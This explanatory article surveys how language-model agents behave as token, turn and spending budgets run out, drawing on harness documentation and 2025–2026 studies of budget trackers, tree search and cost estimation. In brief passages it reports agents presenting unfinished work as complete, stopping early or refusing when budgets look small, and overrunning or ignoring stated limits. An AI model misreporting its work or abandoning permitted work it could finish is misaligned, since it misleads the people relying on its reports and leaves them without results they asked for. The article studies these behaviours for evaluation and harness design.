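# How language-model agents behave as they approach token, step and spending limits

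## What limits do agents run under, and what happens at the limit?

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, calling tools such as a file editor or a search engine and reading the results. A program called the harness runs this loop, executes the tool calls and enforces limits. People usually set limits because every turn costs money and an agent can keep working on a task it has no prospect of finishing. An agent's budget is the number of steps, length of time, sum of money or number of tokens it may use. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, in which providers count a model's input and output.

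As a budget runs low, some agents pace themselves, while others overrun it, rush, stop early or report unfinished work as done. Some hand over a partial result that a person can use. How an agent behaves depends on the model, what the limit counts, whether the agent can see the count, and what the harness does when the budget is gone.

### One bug fix in 31 rounds

The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns some reasoning and, usually, a request to run a tool. The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This loop repeats until the model returns a response with no tool request. One pass through the loop is a turn (other writers use step, round or iteration), and *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) calls the full sequence of turns a trajectory.

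Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, traced one such run, in which Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 31 rounds to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. In round 1 it only planned. In round 10 it read a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and in round 17 it wrote another script for debugging. It ran tests in rounds 23 and 28, also cleaning up its files in round 28, and summarized the fix in round 31. Across all its runs on the same 500-task benchmark, the model used 30% of its rounds to explore the code, 34% to fix it, 17% to validate the fix, and about 10% each to set up and close out.

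A cap of 30 turns would have ended this run one turn before the summary. The edited files would have remained, but their owner would have received no summary of the changes. In the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, Anthropic warns developers to allow one turn for each round of tool calls and one more for the closing message.

Most of the tokens in a run like this are text the model has already read. The model receives the whole conversation again on every turn, so a file it opened in turn 10 is also part of its input in turns 11 to 31. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) writes this growth as a sum. In a simplified case where the opening prompt has P tokens and every turn adds A more, the model reads T × P + A × T(T − 1)/2 tokens over T turns. With P at 5,000 and A at 1,000, a run of 30 turns reads 585,000 tokens. A run of 60 turns reads 2,070,000, about three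 and a half times as many for twice the turns.

Providers reduce this cost with caching. They store the processed form of text the model has already read and charge a fraction of the normal price for reading it again. Even at that discount, cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of the runs Bai and colleagues analyzed. The number of turns therefore strongly affects the bill. Kumar and Pandey studied 600 published coding runs, with medians between 60 and 134 turns depending on the model and harness. They found that turn count explained 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of a tool's output explained 4%. Some of that relationship is arithmetic, because each turn adds to the cost, and the analysis doesn't show that agents could succeed with fewer turns.

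Cutting tokens can increase spending. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again.

Time and tool calls need to be measured separately from tokens. A tool call can incur a fee from an outside service, and reading its result uses tokens. Agents spend time generating text, running tests and waiting. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation harness lets developers limit clock time or "working" time, which excludes waits for a free model connection or a person's approval (*Setting Limits*). Some agents also use resources outside the model. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an internal budget, chiefly tokens, from an external budget of money, time or inventory, such as the warehouse space that a purchasing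 agent fills with each order.

Spending varies from run to run, so a budget that is enough for one run of a task can be too small for another. When Bai and colleagues gave a model the same task four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases token use differed 30-fold.

### Four limits that are easy to confuse

Four separate limits can interrupt a run like the Astropy one, and their names can be confusing. In Docker's *Budget*, a guide to limits in the company's agent harness, `max_tokens` is the total for a whole run, but in a request to a model, a setting with the same name caps a single response.

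| Limit | What it counts | When the count falls or starts over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on one response | Tokens the model generates in one call | At every call |
| Context window | All the text the model can take into account at once, including its new output | When someone shortens the conversation |
| Budget for a task | Tokens, turns, money or time, added up over the run | At a new task or session |
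| Account spending cap | Everything an organization spends with a provider | Usually each month |

When the model reaches the token cap on a single response, it stops even if it is partway through a tool call, and a harness cannot run an incomplete call. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises sending the request again with a higher cap, and the task can continue.

According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, most of the company's current models have a context window of up to a million tokens, of which a single response can make up 128,000. If the conversation alone is too long, the provider returns an error, and if the window fills while the model is writing, the response stops there. A harness can avoid both by compaction, which means replacing older parts of the conversation with a summary. Compaction frees space in the window but doesn't restore any of the run's budget. Docker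 keeps its running count through compaction and adds the model call that writes the summary. Caching, by contrast, makes text cheaper but doesn't reduce the space it takes up in the window.

A task budget has to cover every sub-agent the agent starts. Docker makes all agents that name the same budget share a single allowance, because otherwise a run could multiply its spending by starting more sub-agents.

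The account cap limits an organization's total spending across all tasks. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly caps from $500 to $200,000 for its standard tiers. Once an organization reaches its cap, the provider refuses further requests until the next month begins or the organization obtains a higher limit. Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describes much the same arrangement for limits that customers set. Because everyone on the account shares the cap, an agent can lose access to its model halfway through a cheap task if another agent has spent the money. Anthropic offers companies a cap per developer for this reason.

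### Who does the counting

Under a hard cap, the harness or the provider tracks usage and stops the run at the limit, whatever the agent is doing. The agent need not know that the cap exists. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* tells developers to keep enforcement outside the agent's loop, so that a cleverly worded prompt can't get the agent past its budget. A hard cap may not stop a run immediately, though. Docker's harness compares spending with the cap only between turns, so it lets the turn in progress finish.

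An advisory budget is a limit that an agent is told about and expected to respect, but nothing stops the run if the agent exceeds it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* calls such a budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". In that system, the provider's server keeps count and shows the model a running countdown. An agent that is told its budget only once and gets no countdown has to keep its own tally.

A soft cost puts a price on spending without setting a maximum. Whoever computes the bill, or the score in training, counts the spending. Let V be the value of the result, C the amount spent, B the budget and λ the price of one unit, here a token. Under a hard cap, the goal is to maximize V while keeping C no greater than B, whereas under a soft cost it is to maximize V − λC. A hard cap therefore adds no charge for tokens within the budget and allows none beyond it. A soft cost charges λ for every token,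 so the agent does best to stop as soon as another token would add less than λ to the value of the result. An agent will act on that price only if its training included it or someone tells the agent about it.

AWS recommends throttling an agent's requests as a daily budget runs down, so that heavy but normal use can continue at a lower rate. It recommends reserving cut-offs for individual runaway sessions.

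### What the harness does at the limit

Some harnesses simply return an error when a run reaches its limit. In Anthropic's toolkit, a run that reaches its turn cap returns an error code and no final response. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a similar exception, `MaxTurnsExceeded`. In the post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer on OpenAI's forum complains that they couldn't retrieve the agent's output or the last tool result, although the agent seemed to have done some of the work. Developers who use OpenAI's toolkit can have the harness return a message instead of the exception, and the example provided begins "I couldn't finish within the turn limit." The developer writes this message before the run starts, so it doesn't show how far the agent got, even though it reads like the agent's own report.

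A harness or provider can also truncate the text and pass on the partial result. The danger is that a partial answer may look complete. Anthropic advises developers to append a notice that the response is incomplete.

A harness that requires a final answer has to request it while the agent still has enough budget to write one. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown*, from the documentation of a small open-source program that coordinates coding agents, describes one rule for doing this. When 20% or less of the budget remains, or the agent reaches its step limit, the program gives the agent one last turn to commit its work and write a summary. An agent stopped at the 20% threshold loses any further work it could have done with the rest of its budget.

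Evaluators more often submit whatever the agent has produced when it reaches the limit. In UK AISI's harness, the run exits early and the scorer marks the existing output, "nearly always" as incorrect. That expectation fits a puzzle with one right answer better than a coding task, where the files on disk may already contain a working fix at the cut-off.

Finally, the harness can pause until someone grants more budget. Docker's harness does this at its iteration cap, where it prompts the user to choose whether to continue. It does not prompt at a budget limit, on the view that someone who deliberately sets a ceiling should have to edit the configuration to raise it. A pause loses less than the alternatives because it keeps the conversation intact, but someone must be available to respond.

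When a sub-agent called as a tool reaches its limit, UK AISI's harness sends the calling model a message saying so and continues the run. The calling model can then try another approach with what remains of its own budget.

### Measuring graceful degradation

An agent degrades gracefully if it meets three measurable conditions when given a smaller budget: it produces a smaller but still usable result, uses about as much as the budget states, and truthfully reports what is missing.

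Evaluators measure value by running the same tasks at several budgets and recording what the agent delivers at each one. For all-or-nothing tasks, the measure is within-budget success, the share of tasks solved before the budget runs out. For tasks where partial results are worth something, it is the average credit earned. An agent that delivers nothing at half the budget and everything at the full budget is brittle, however good its final score.

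The figures to record for overruns are how many runs exceed the budget and by how much. Docker's guide shows a run that stopped at $0.0312 against a cap of $0.0300, an overrun of 4%. But a hard cap keeps overruns small whatever the agent does. To learn whether the agent itself respects a budget, testers have to state the limit without enforcing it. Natural compliance is the share of runs that end within budget under those conditions.

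To judge whether an agent is honest, evaluators have to compare its final report with the work. They can check, for example, whether all tests pass when the agent wrote that they do, and whether it listed the parts it left undone. The most interesting figure is the share of unfinished runs that the agent reported as complete. Runs that ended in an error have no report, so they belong in a separate category.

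A single success rate doesn't show what happened when runs reached their limits. Lin and colleagues follow a common convention: if a run exceeds its token cap, they truncate it and count it as a failure. An agent that was one turn from finishing therefore gets the same zero as one that had been opening the same file for an hour or one that had finished two of the job's three parts. Agents with equal success rates can also differ in how many turns they need. In Lin and colleagues' tests on real software bugs, with a cap of 160 turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 68.8% of tasks. Sonnet took about 21 turns per run and Gemini about 37, so their success rates might well have differed under a cap of 30.

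The pass rate also doesn't reflect what an agent wrote about the tasks it failed. An agent that lists the tests still failing gets the same zero as one that says it fixed the bug. Nor does a pass show whether the run finished within its budget, since a run that was cut off may still pass the test. Docker's evaluation tool therefore records a budget stop in a separate field and leaves the pass or fail verdict unchanged.

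## What changes when an agent is told how much budget remains?

Raising a hard cap helps only the runs that would otherwise have hit it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues found that very few runs by web-search agents hit the cap once it is moderately high. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent searching to answer. The model had one tool for searching and another for reading web pages, each with its own cap, and the prompt didn't mention the caps.

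| Cap on each tool | Correct answers | Searches per question | Pages read per question | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| 10, with Budget Tracker | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

Raising the search cap from 30 to 100 hardly changed the agent's searching. At a cap of 50, the agent used up its searches on fewer than 1% of questions. Its context window wasn't full either. It stopped because it thought it had a good enough answer or because it was stuck, and nothing in its context showed that most of its searches remained.

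A second reason for the plateau is that more searches of the same kind add little, even for an agent that makes them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, searched much more, and 43% of its runs reached a cap of 30 searches. When the cap was raised to 100, its average rose from 23 searches to 30, but its accuracy rose only from 9.0% to 10.0%.

### Budget Tracker

Liu and colleagues' remedy is a short addition to the prompt called Budget Tracker. The initial prompt describes separate budgets for search queries and web pages. The agent may send several queries at once, and each uses one unit of the query budget. After every tool result, the harness inserts the number of queries used, queries remaining, pages used and pages remaining. The model's next piece of reasoning follows these numbers, and the prompt requires the model to justify its choice of tool there by the remaining budget.

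The opening prompt also tells the agent how to spend at each level.

| Budget remaining | Queries per turn | Pages per turn | What the agent should aim for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% or more | 3 to 5, varied | Up to 2 or 3 | Explore broadly |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3, refined | 1 or 2 | Close the main gaps |
| 10% to 30% | 1 | At most 1 | Check one critical fact or finish |
| Under 10%, or one budget gone | One query or one page in total, if essential | (same allowance) | Avoid the exhausted tool, and answer "None" if still unsure |

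The tracker gives the agent both a count and a policy for using it. Liu and colleagues didn't test the count without the policy, so their results don't show the effect of the count alone.

Tests of the tracker used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH (a Chinese counterpart with 289 questions) and HLE-Search (200 very hard questions that require searching). With caps of 100, accuracy was 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points higher with the tracker in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Some of these gains are no larger than the spread between repeated runs.

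With the tracker and a cap of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well on BrowseComp as it had with a cap of 100 and no tracker, and it cost 31% less. But with the cap at 10 in both cases, the tracker made each question more expensive because the agent read more pages. Adding the tracker without lowering the cap is therefore unlikely to reduce spending.

The largest gain came in coding. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, using mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. With a cap of 50 tool calls, the budget tracker raised the share of bugs fixed from 36.8% to 55.4%. The number of calls stayed at about 46, and the cost rose from 18.5 to 18.9 cents per bug. With a cap of 70, the share fixed rose from 63.0% to 70.0%.

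An average of 46 calls under a cap of 50 means the cap was cutting off many of these runs. The most likely explanation for the gain is that an agent with a counter submits its fix in time. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes the same problem. Its harness shows the agent how many of its 120 allowed commands it has used, because agents without this count tended to explore until the budget was gone and submit nothing. The same kind of message can therefore keep a search agent going when it would have quit early and make a coding agent finish sooner when it would have overrun.

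In one test, a budget tracker helped an agent that was nowhere near its limit. On 114 customer-service tasks for a shop, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 6.6 tool calls whether the cap was 30 or 50. At a cap of 50, the tracker raised its success rate from 59.0% to 63.2% with almost the same number of calls, so the gain is very unlikely to have come from rationing. The instruction to justify each call may have helped, or almost any extra instruction might have.

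### BATS: follow the lead or drop it

Liu and colleagues built a fuller method, BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), around the same tracker. The agent first sorts the clues in the question into broad ones, such as a person's profession, which it uses to find candidates, and narrow details, which it uses to check them. It then keeps its plan as a branching checklist, marking each step as pending, done, failed or partly done and noting how many queries and pages the step used. It never deletes a step, so that it doesn't repeat a failed search.

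When the agent proposes an answer, a verification prompt gives the model the question, the work so far, the answer and the remaining budget. The model checks the answer against every clue and then makes one of three decisions:

- **Success**, if the answer satisfies all the clues.
- **Continue**, if a few clues remain unchecked, the line of inquiry is sound and there is enough budget to pursue it.
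- **Pivot**, if the approach has a basic flaw, if searches for some fact keep failing, or if the remaining budget can't pay for another serious attempt along the same line.

Before a pivot, the model summarizes what it found and why the attempt failed. This summary replaces the old history, and the agent starts again with a different approach. Even after a success, the agent starts a new attempt with whatever budget is left. The run ends when either budget runs out, and a judging prompt then picks the best of the verified answers.

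With caps of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, BATS nearly doubled the plain agent's score on BrowseComp, from 12.6% to 24.6%. It also raised the score from 31.5% to 46.0% on BrowseComp-ZH and from 20.5% to 27.0% on HLE-Search. But on BrowseComp it averaged 87 searches and 14 pages per question and cost about $1.10, roughly eleven times as much as the plain agent.

A fairer comparison lets the plain agent spend the same money on repeated independent runs and take a majority vote, and BATS still does better. On BrowseComp-ZH, a version of BATS that stops at its first verified answer scored above 37% for about $0.23 per question, while the plain agent needed more than $0.50 in repeated runs for a similar score.

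Much of the improvement comes from checking and retrying. On BrowseComp, BATS scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first verified answer, and later attempts added 5.9 points. Removing verification from the early-stopping version lowered its score to 15.4%, and removing planning as well lowered it to 14.6%, the same as the tracker alone. Knowing the budget helps here largely because the agent can use it to decide what to do next.

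### How Anthropic's task budgets count

In Anthropic's advisory task budgets, the server inserts a countdown into the conversation and updates it as the model writes and reads tool results. The countdown includes the model's thinking, tool calls, tool results and final text. According to Anthropic, the system returns an error for budgets below 20,000 tokens. A budget far too small for the task can make Claude refuse the task or stop early.

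The budget counts each piece of text once, although the client sends the whole conversation again with every request. Anthropic's documentation gives an example in which Claude has 100,000 tokens to check code for security problems. The first three columns below follow that example, and the last applies the same counting rule to a client that makes a bookkeeping mistake.

| Request | New tokens counted | Correct countdown at the end | Countdown after double counting |
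| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,000 for thinking and a tool call | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 for the tool's result and 4,000 for thinking and another call | 88,200 | 83,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 for the second result and 6,000 for the report | 81,000 | 69,200 |

The three requests use 19,000 tokens of the 100,000-token budget. A client can make the countdown wrong by misusing the optional setting `remaining`, which sets where the server's countdown starts. If the client subtracts the first 5,000 tokens itself and sends `remaining` as 95,000 with the second request, the server subtracts the same 5,000 again, because the old messages are still in the conversation. By the end of the third request, the countdown shows Claude 69,200 tokens left when 81,000 remain.

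The error grows with the run, because it equals everything spent before the current request. If a client keeps doing this, the countdown will reach about zero when the agent has used only half its budget. Anthropic warned in an earlier version of the documentation that Claude then wraps up sooner than the budget requires. It also said there that only the model, not the developer, can see the countdown. A developer would notice the agent stopping early but couldn't directly see why.

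The `remaining` setting is for clients that replace old messages with a summary themselves, because the server can't count messages it no longer receives. If the total was 128,000 tokens and the deleted messages used 45,000, the client should send 83,000 as `remaining` with every request from then on. It shouldn't subtract the summary's tokens, because the server will count those itself. Changing the figure on each request also prevents the provider from reusing cached text.

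A new message from the user starts a fresh budget, but the countdown currently still subtracts earlier exchanges that remain in the conversation. An agent that has just run out of budget may therefore restart with a low countdown when the user writes "Continue".

Anthropic advises developers to measure how much their tasks use without a budget, then set the initial budget near the 99th percentile of that usage. It does not compare success rates with and without the countdown of remaining budget.

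### Once, or every turn

Other developers repeatedly update the agent on its budget. The harness in *SWE-Master* (2026) tells a coding agent after every turn how many steps it has left. In *W&D* (2026), a research agent gets a countdown and, when it reaches its turn limit, an order to answer. The harness in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) notifies the agent each time it has used another tenth of its budget, and at nine tenths it sends a message beginning "FINISH NOW". None of these designs isolates the effect of repeating the updates.

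*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) isolates the effect of telling agents how much budget remains, with time as the budget. Two copies of a model had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate a job contract. The simulation deducted time for each message at a speaking rate of 150 words a minute. Some pairs learned the deadline only at the start, while others also received the number of seconds left with every message. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest, 32% of the pairs that received these updates reached a deal, compared with 4% of those that didn't. First offers were worth about the same in both groups, but agents that received updates were much more likely to accept an offer.

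Perhaps the first group had simply lost sight of the deadline. To check, Sehgal and colleagues ran a further version in which every message repeated the original time limit without saying how much was left. These are the shares of negotiations that ended in a deal:

| What the agents were told | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit stated once | 2.3% | 19.0% | 40.0% |
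| Same limit repeated | 6.7% | 16.3% | 47.3% |
| Remaining time every turn | 23.0% | 28.0% | 68.0% |

Reminding the agents of the limit helped two of the models a little, and the updated countdown helped all three more. But an exact number isn't always necessary. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals when each message only warned that the deadline was approaching and urged it to hurry than it did with the countdown. It also did better when the prompt told it to estimate the elapsed time itself (35.7%, against 23.7% with the countdown). That instruction helped GPT-4.1 less than the countdown did, and it didn't help GPT-5-mini at all.

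The effect of a limit depends heavily on its unit. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of seconds. An agent can count messages by looking at the conversation, but it has no clock. This suggests that a countdown would help most with resources the agent can't count for itself, which would include tokens, but the experiments on tokens don't support this.

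The negotiation results generalize only partly. Only five of the ten model configurations in the main comparison showed a statistically significant improvement, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals with or without a countdown. Negotiation also differs from coding, because a negotiator short of time can accept the current offer, while a coding agent short of tokens usually has no finished fix to submit.

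### Changing only the message

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a placebo because adding any sentence to a prompt, even one unrelated to budgets, can change what a model does. The agent repaired small Python programs. Each turn, it submitted a complete program and learned how many hidden tests the program passed. The main experiment used the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B on 136 programs, with four runs each. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

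One version of the prompt stated the budget. Another contained a sentence of similar length telling the agent that its task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. A third added nothing. The figures are the share of runs that repaired the program:

| Added sentence | No budget enforced | Cap of 1,532 tokens enforced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.5% | 53.5% |
| Unrelated sentence | Not tested | 60.7% |
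| Statement of the budget | 76.5% | 57.9% |

Stating the cap raised repairs by 4.4 points over saying nothing, but the placebo, an unrelated sentence, raised them by 7.2. A comparison with silence alone would have made budget information look modestly helpful. The difference between stating the cap and the placebo was −2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.2 to +0.7. Under a tighter cap, it was −4.2 points, with an interval from −8.1 to −0.2.

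Repeating the remaining budget on every turn didn't improve results. In a smaller comparison, agents that received a countdown each turn repaired 58.0% of programs, compared with 58.7% for agents that received an irrelevant log message each turn. Telling agents to plan their work, or warning them that the run would end at the limit, also made no clear difference.

This is the cleanest test of the message itself, but its agents had little to decide. With two attempts and no files to explore, an agent can't do much with its budget except write a shorter program, so the result doesn't show that a countdown is useless over 50 tool calls. Nabi and colleagues also used only one placebo, a sentence about evaluations, which may not be neutral. Still, their result means that small gains measured against an unchanged prompt, including most of Budget Tracker's gains on search questions, could come from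 adding any text at all. The 18.6-point gain in coding is harder to explain that way.

*Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, from the company research team Ramp Labs, reports a second negative result, on the same benchmark and harness in which Budget Tracker did so well. The team ran GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, with a prompt that showed a live count of a 50,000-token budget and warned that the agent would fail the task if it ran over. In more than 14,000 messages, from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. Success rates, spending and the number of turns didn't meaningfully change. Ramp Labs then told the agent that its grade would fall as it spent more, which also had no effect. When given a tool for requesting more budget, the agent never called it in over 5,000 turns.

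Three differences might explain why one counter helped so much and the other not at all. The experiments used different models. Liu and colleagues counted tool calls, which an agent can plan directly (one call to edit, one to test, one to submit), while Ramp Labs counted tokens, and a model can't easily tell how many tokens its next action will use. Budget Tracker also gave the agent instructions for each budget level, whereas the Ramp Labs counter gave only the number and the penalty. The instructions and the choice of unit seem likelier explanations than the models, but neither experiment varied them one at a time.

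Even when agents react to a stated budget, they may react badly. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tools with listed prices, from 18 units for a local search to 260 for a deep-research service, and varied the budget. On 115 questions that required the deep-research service, the cheapest successful route cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 never bought the service with a budget of 202, which was too small to pay for it. It bought the service once with a budget of 370 and three times with a budget of 644.

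Wu and colleagues then used 72 questions that cheap sources could answer, and the agents still spent more when told they had a larger budget. As the budget rose from 90 to 480 units, average spending rose from 34 to 90 for GPT-5.4, from 122 to 191 for Claude Sonnet and from 116 to 248 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini bought unneeded deep research on 1.4% of these questions with the smallest budget and on 19.4% with the largest. Claude Sonnet and Gemini exceeded the smallest budget on average. Small models not trained on budgets also overspend often, even when shown the total and remaining budget, according to *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026).

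### Letting the harness act on the count

If a model can't be relied on to act on its remaining budget, the harness can do so instead. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, criticize BATS for leaving budget management to the model's judgment and for stepping in too late to abandon a failing attempt midway. Their alternative, the Budget-Aware Value Tree, tells the model the budget once, when it drafts an initial plan, and then uses a formula based on the remaining budget to choose which line of inquiry to extend.

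The harness stores the research as a tree. Each node is a state of the work so far, and each branch is a possible next step, such as a search. After every step, the same model acts as a critic and estimates how much the step added. Li and colleagues ask for this estimate instead of an overall score because models tend to overrate their own work. If the running total of these estimates passes a threshold, the agent writes an answer. If the step added something but not enough, the agent goes deeper along that branch. If it added nothing, the agent tries a different direction.

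To choose the next node, the harness works out the fraction of tool calls remaining and the fraction of tokens remaining, and takes the smaller as r. It then picks node i, with value Vᵢ, with probability

P(i) = Vᵢ^(1/r) / Σⱼ Vⱼ^(1/r)

Suppose one of two nodes has twice the value of the other. With the full budget, the exponent 1/r is 1 and the odds are 2 to 1 for the better node, so the harness still explores the weaker one a third of the time. With a quarter of the budget left, the exponent is 4 and the odds are 16 to 1. With a tenth left, they are 1,024 to 1. The agent therefore explores more at first and concentrates on the best node as the budget shrinks. If the tool calls run out or the tokens run low before there is any answer, the harness takes the best unfinished branch and makes the model answer from what it has.

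Li and colleagues tested their formula on four sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. They compared it with a majority vote over repeated independent runs under the same caps. With five tool calls, the open model GPT-OSS-20B gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time using the formula, against 19.4% with repeated runs, which reached only 33.4% even with 20 calls. The non-reasoning model Qwen3-30B scored 38.6% using the formula with five calls, against 29.3% using repeated runs with 20. Li and colleagues didn't compare the formula with BATS or a plain countdown, so we can't tell from these results whether it beats telling the agent how much budget remains.

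Li and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough budget, the search will almost certainly reach an answer that passes the threshold. They assume there is a path on which every step raises the critic's score by at least a fixed amount. The proof does not guarantee that the answer is right, since the critic could be wrong.

Adding the parts one at a time, with GPT-OSS-20B and ten tool calls, gives more useful evidence. Repeated runs scored 26.8%. A tree search that picked nodes at random scored 21.5% because it spread a small budget over too many branches. Adding the critic raised the score to 30.9%, and then choosing nodes based on the remaining budget raised it to 38.8%.

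## Can agents tell how much budget a task will need?

A countdown shows an agent how much budget it has left, but the agent also has to estimate how much the rest of the task will need. With 20,000 tokens left, it should act differently depending on whether the fix needs another 5,000 or another 50,000. Budget Tracker largely avoided this problem by prescribing what to do at each level of remaining budget. Without such instructions, the agent has to make the estimate itself, and if it guesses too high, it may stop when it could have finished.

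### Recording a run and replaying it

Lin and colleagues built BAGEN (short for "Budget-Aware Agent") to measure these estimates. First, an agent attempts a task while the researchers log every turn, the tokens it used and the final outcome. The agent doesn't work to a budget in this phase, although a run that exceeds the environment's cap counts as a failure. For each logged turn except the last, the researchers then show the same model the history up to that point, the tokens used on each turn and the total budget, and ask whether the task can still finish within that budget. The model must answer with a range for the tokens still needed, such as 900 to 1,100, or with "impossible". A 12-turn run therefore yields 11 estimates to compare with the tokens the run went on to use.

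Lin and colleagues kept the estimates out of the original run because making them uses tokens, so an agent that estimated as it worked would increase the token use it was trying to predict.

The experiments covered GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Qwen3-235B in four environments. Each model made 128 runs per environment, except on SWE-bench, where it made 64.

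| Environment | Task | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto targets on a small grid, where a wrong push can be irreversible | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions by searching for several facts | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Fix real bugs in public software projects | 160 turns, with estimates in tokens |
| Warehouse | Manage a distributor's orders, stock and cash for about five months | Money, weeks and storage space |

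Warehouse has no natural point of success, since more cash is always better. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each logged run a cash target and three resource limits after the fact, chosen so that half the runs met them.

### The scoring rule for ranges

Let R be the cost that really remained, and let L and H be the low and high ends of the model's range. For runs that succeeded, the score is

S = max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R) if L ≤ R ≤ H, and 0 otherwise.

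Suppose the agent went on to spend 1,000 more tokens:

| Model's answer | Width of the range | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 to 1,100 | 200 | 0.8 |
| 600 to 1,400 | 800 | 0.2 |
| 700 to 950 | 250 | 0, because the range misses 1,000 |
| "Impossible" | None | 0, because the run succeeded |

The rule penalizes uncertainty more heavily near the end of a run. A range 200 tokens wide earns at most 0.8 when 1,000 tokens remain, but at most 0.2 when 250 remain. The prompt asks for a range as tight as possible that still covers the true cost, but it sets no confidence level, so frequent misses don't mean that a model failed to meet a required coverage rate, such as 90%.

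### Optimistic estimates and late alarms

The models that solved the most tasks didn't give the best estimates. On SWE-bench, Opus solved 71.9% of tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 57.8%, but the true cost fell within 30.3% of Opus's estimated ranges and 44.3% of GPT-5.2's. On Search-R1, Opus again solved the most tasks, but Sonnet gave better ranges.

Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They describe the estimation measure inconsistently, as the accuracy of the ranges in one place and the judgment of whether the task could finish in another. With at most 20 combinations of model and environment, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to 0.7. Qwen solved the fewest tasks in all three environments that have a success rate, and it also estimated poorly. On Search-R1,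 none of its ranges contained the true cost.

In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it, and within an environment the weaker models were more optimistic. All the models had the token count for every past turn, so missing usage data can't explain the bias.

Failing agents were also slow to recognize that they were failing. After 60% of the budget was gone, the models still judged more than 70% of the failing runs feasible. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

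Seeing more of a run didn't reliably help models predict whether it would finish. Lin and colleagues scored these predictions with macro-F1, which averages how well a model identifies runs that will finish and runs that won't. Gemini's score on Sokoban was 40.0% at the first turn and 61.9% over all turns, while Qwen's score on SWE-bench fell from 47.6% to 35.1%.

An agent may grow less confident during a task even when it is going to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), models estimated the probability of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through coding runs. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, while 27% of the runs succeeded. Its estimates fell about as much on runs that went on to succeed as on those that failed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black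 and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models instead became more overconfident as a task progressed. It also found that models chose which tasks to attempt roughly rationally given their estimates, so their poor decisions came from the estimates.

### Stopping when the agent answers "impossible"

Lin and colleagues applied a simple policy to the logged runs: stop the first time the model answers "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings differ greatly between environments:

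| Model | Search-R1 | Sokoban | SWE-bench | Warehouse | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 90.9% | 64.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.5% | 10.8% | 29.1% | 41.9% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 27.9% | 45.2% | 74.3% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 48.0% | 50.7% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.4% | 12.8% | 7.0% | 85.4% | 38.8% |

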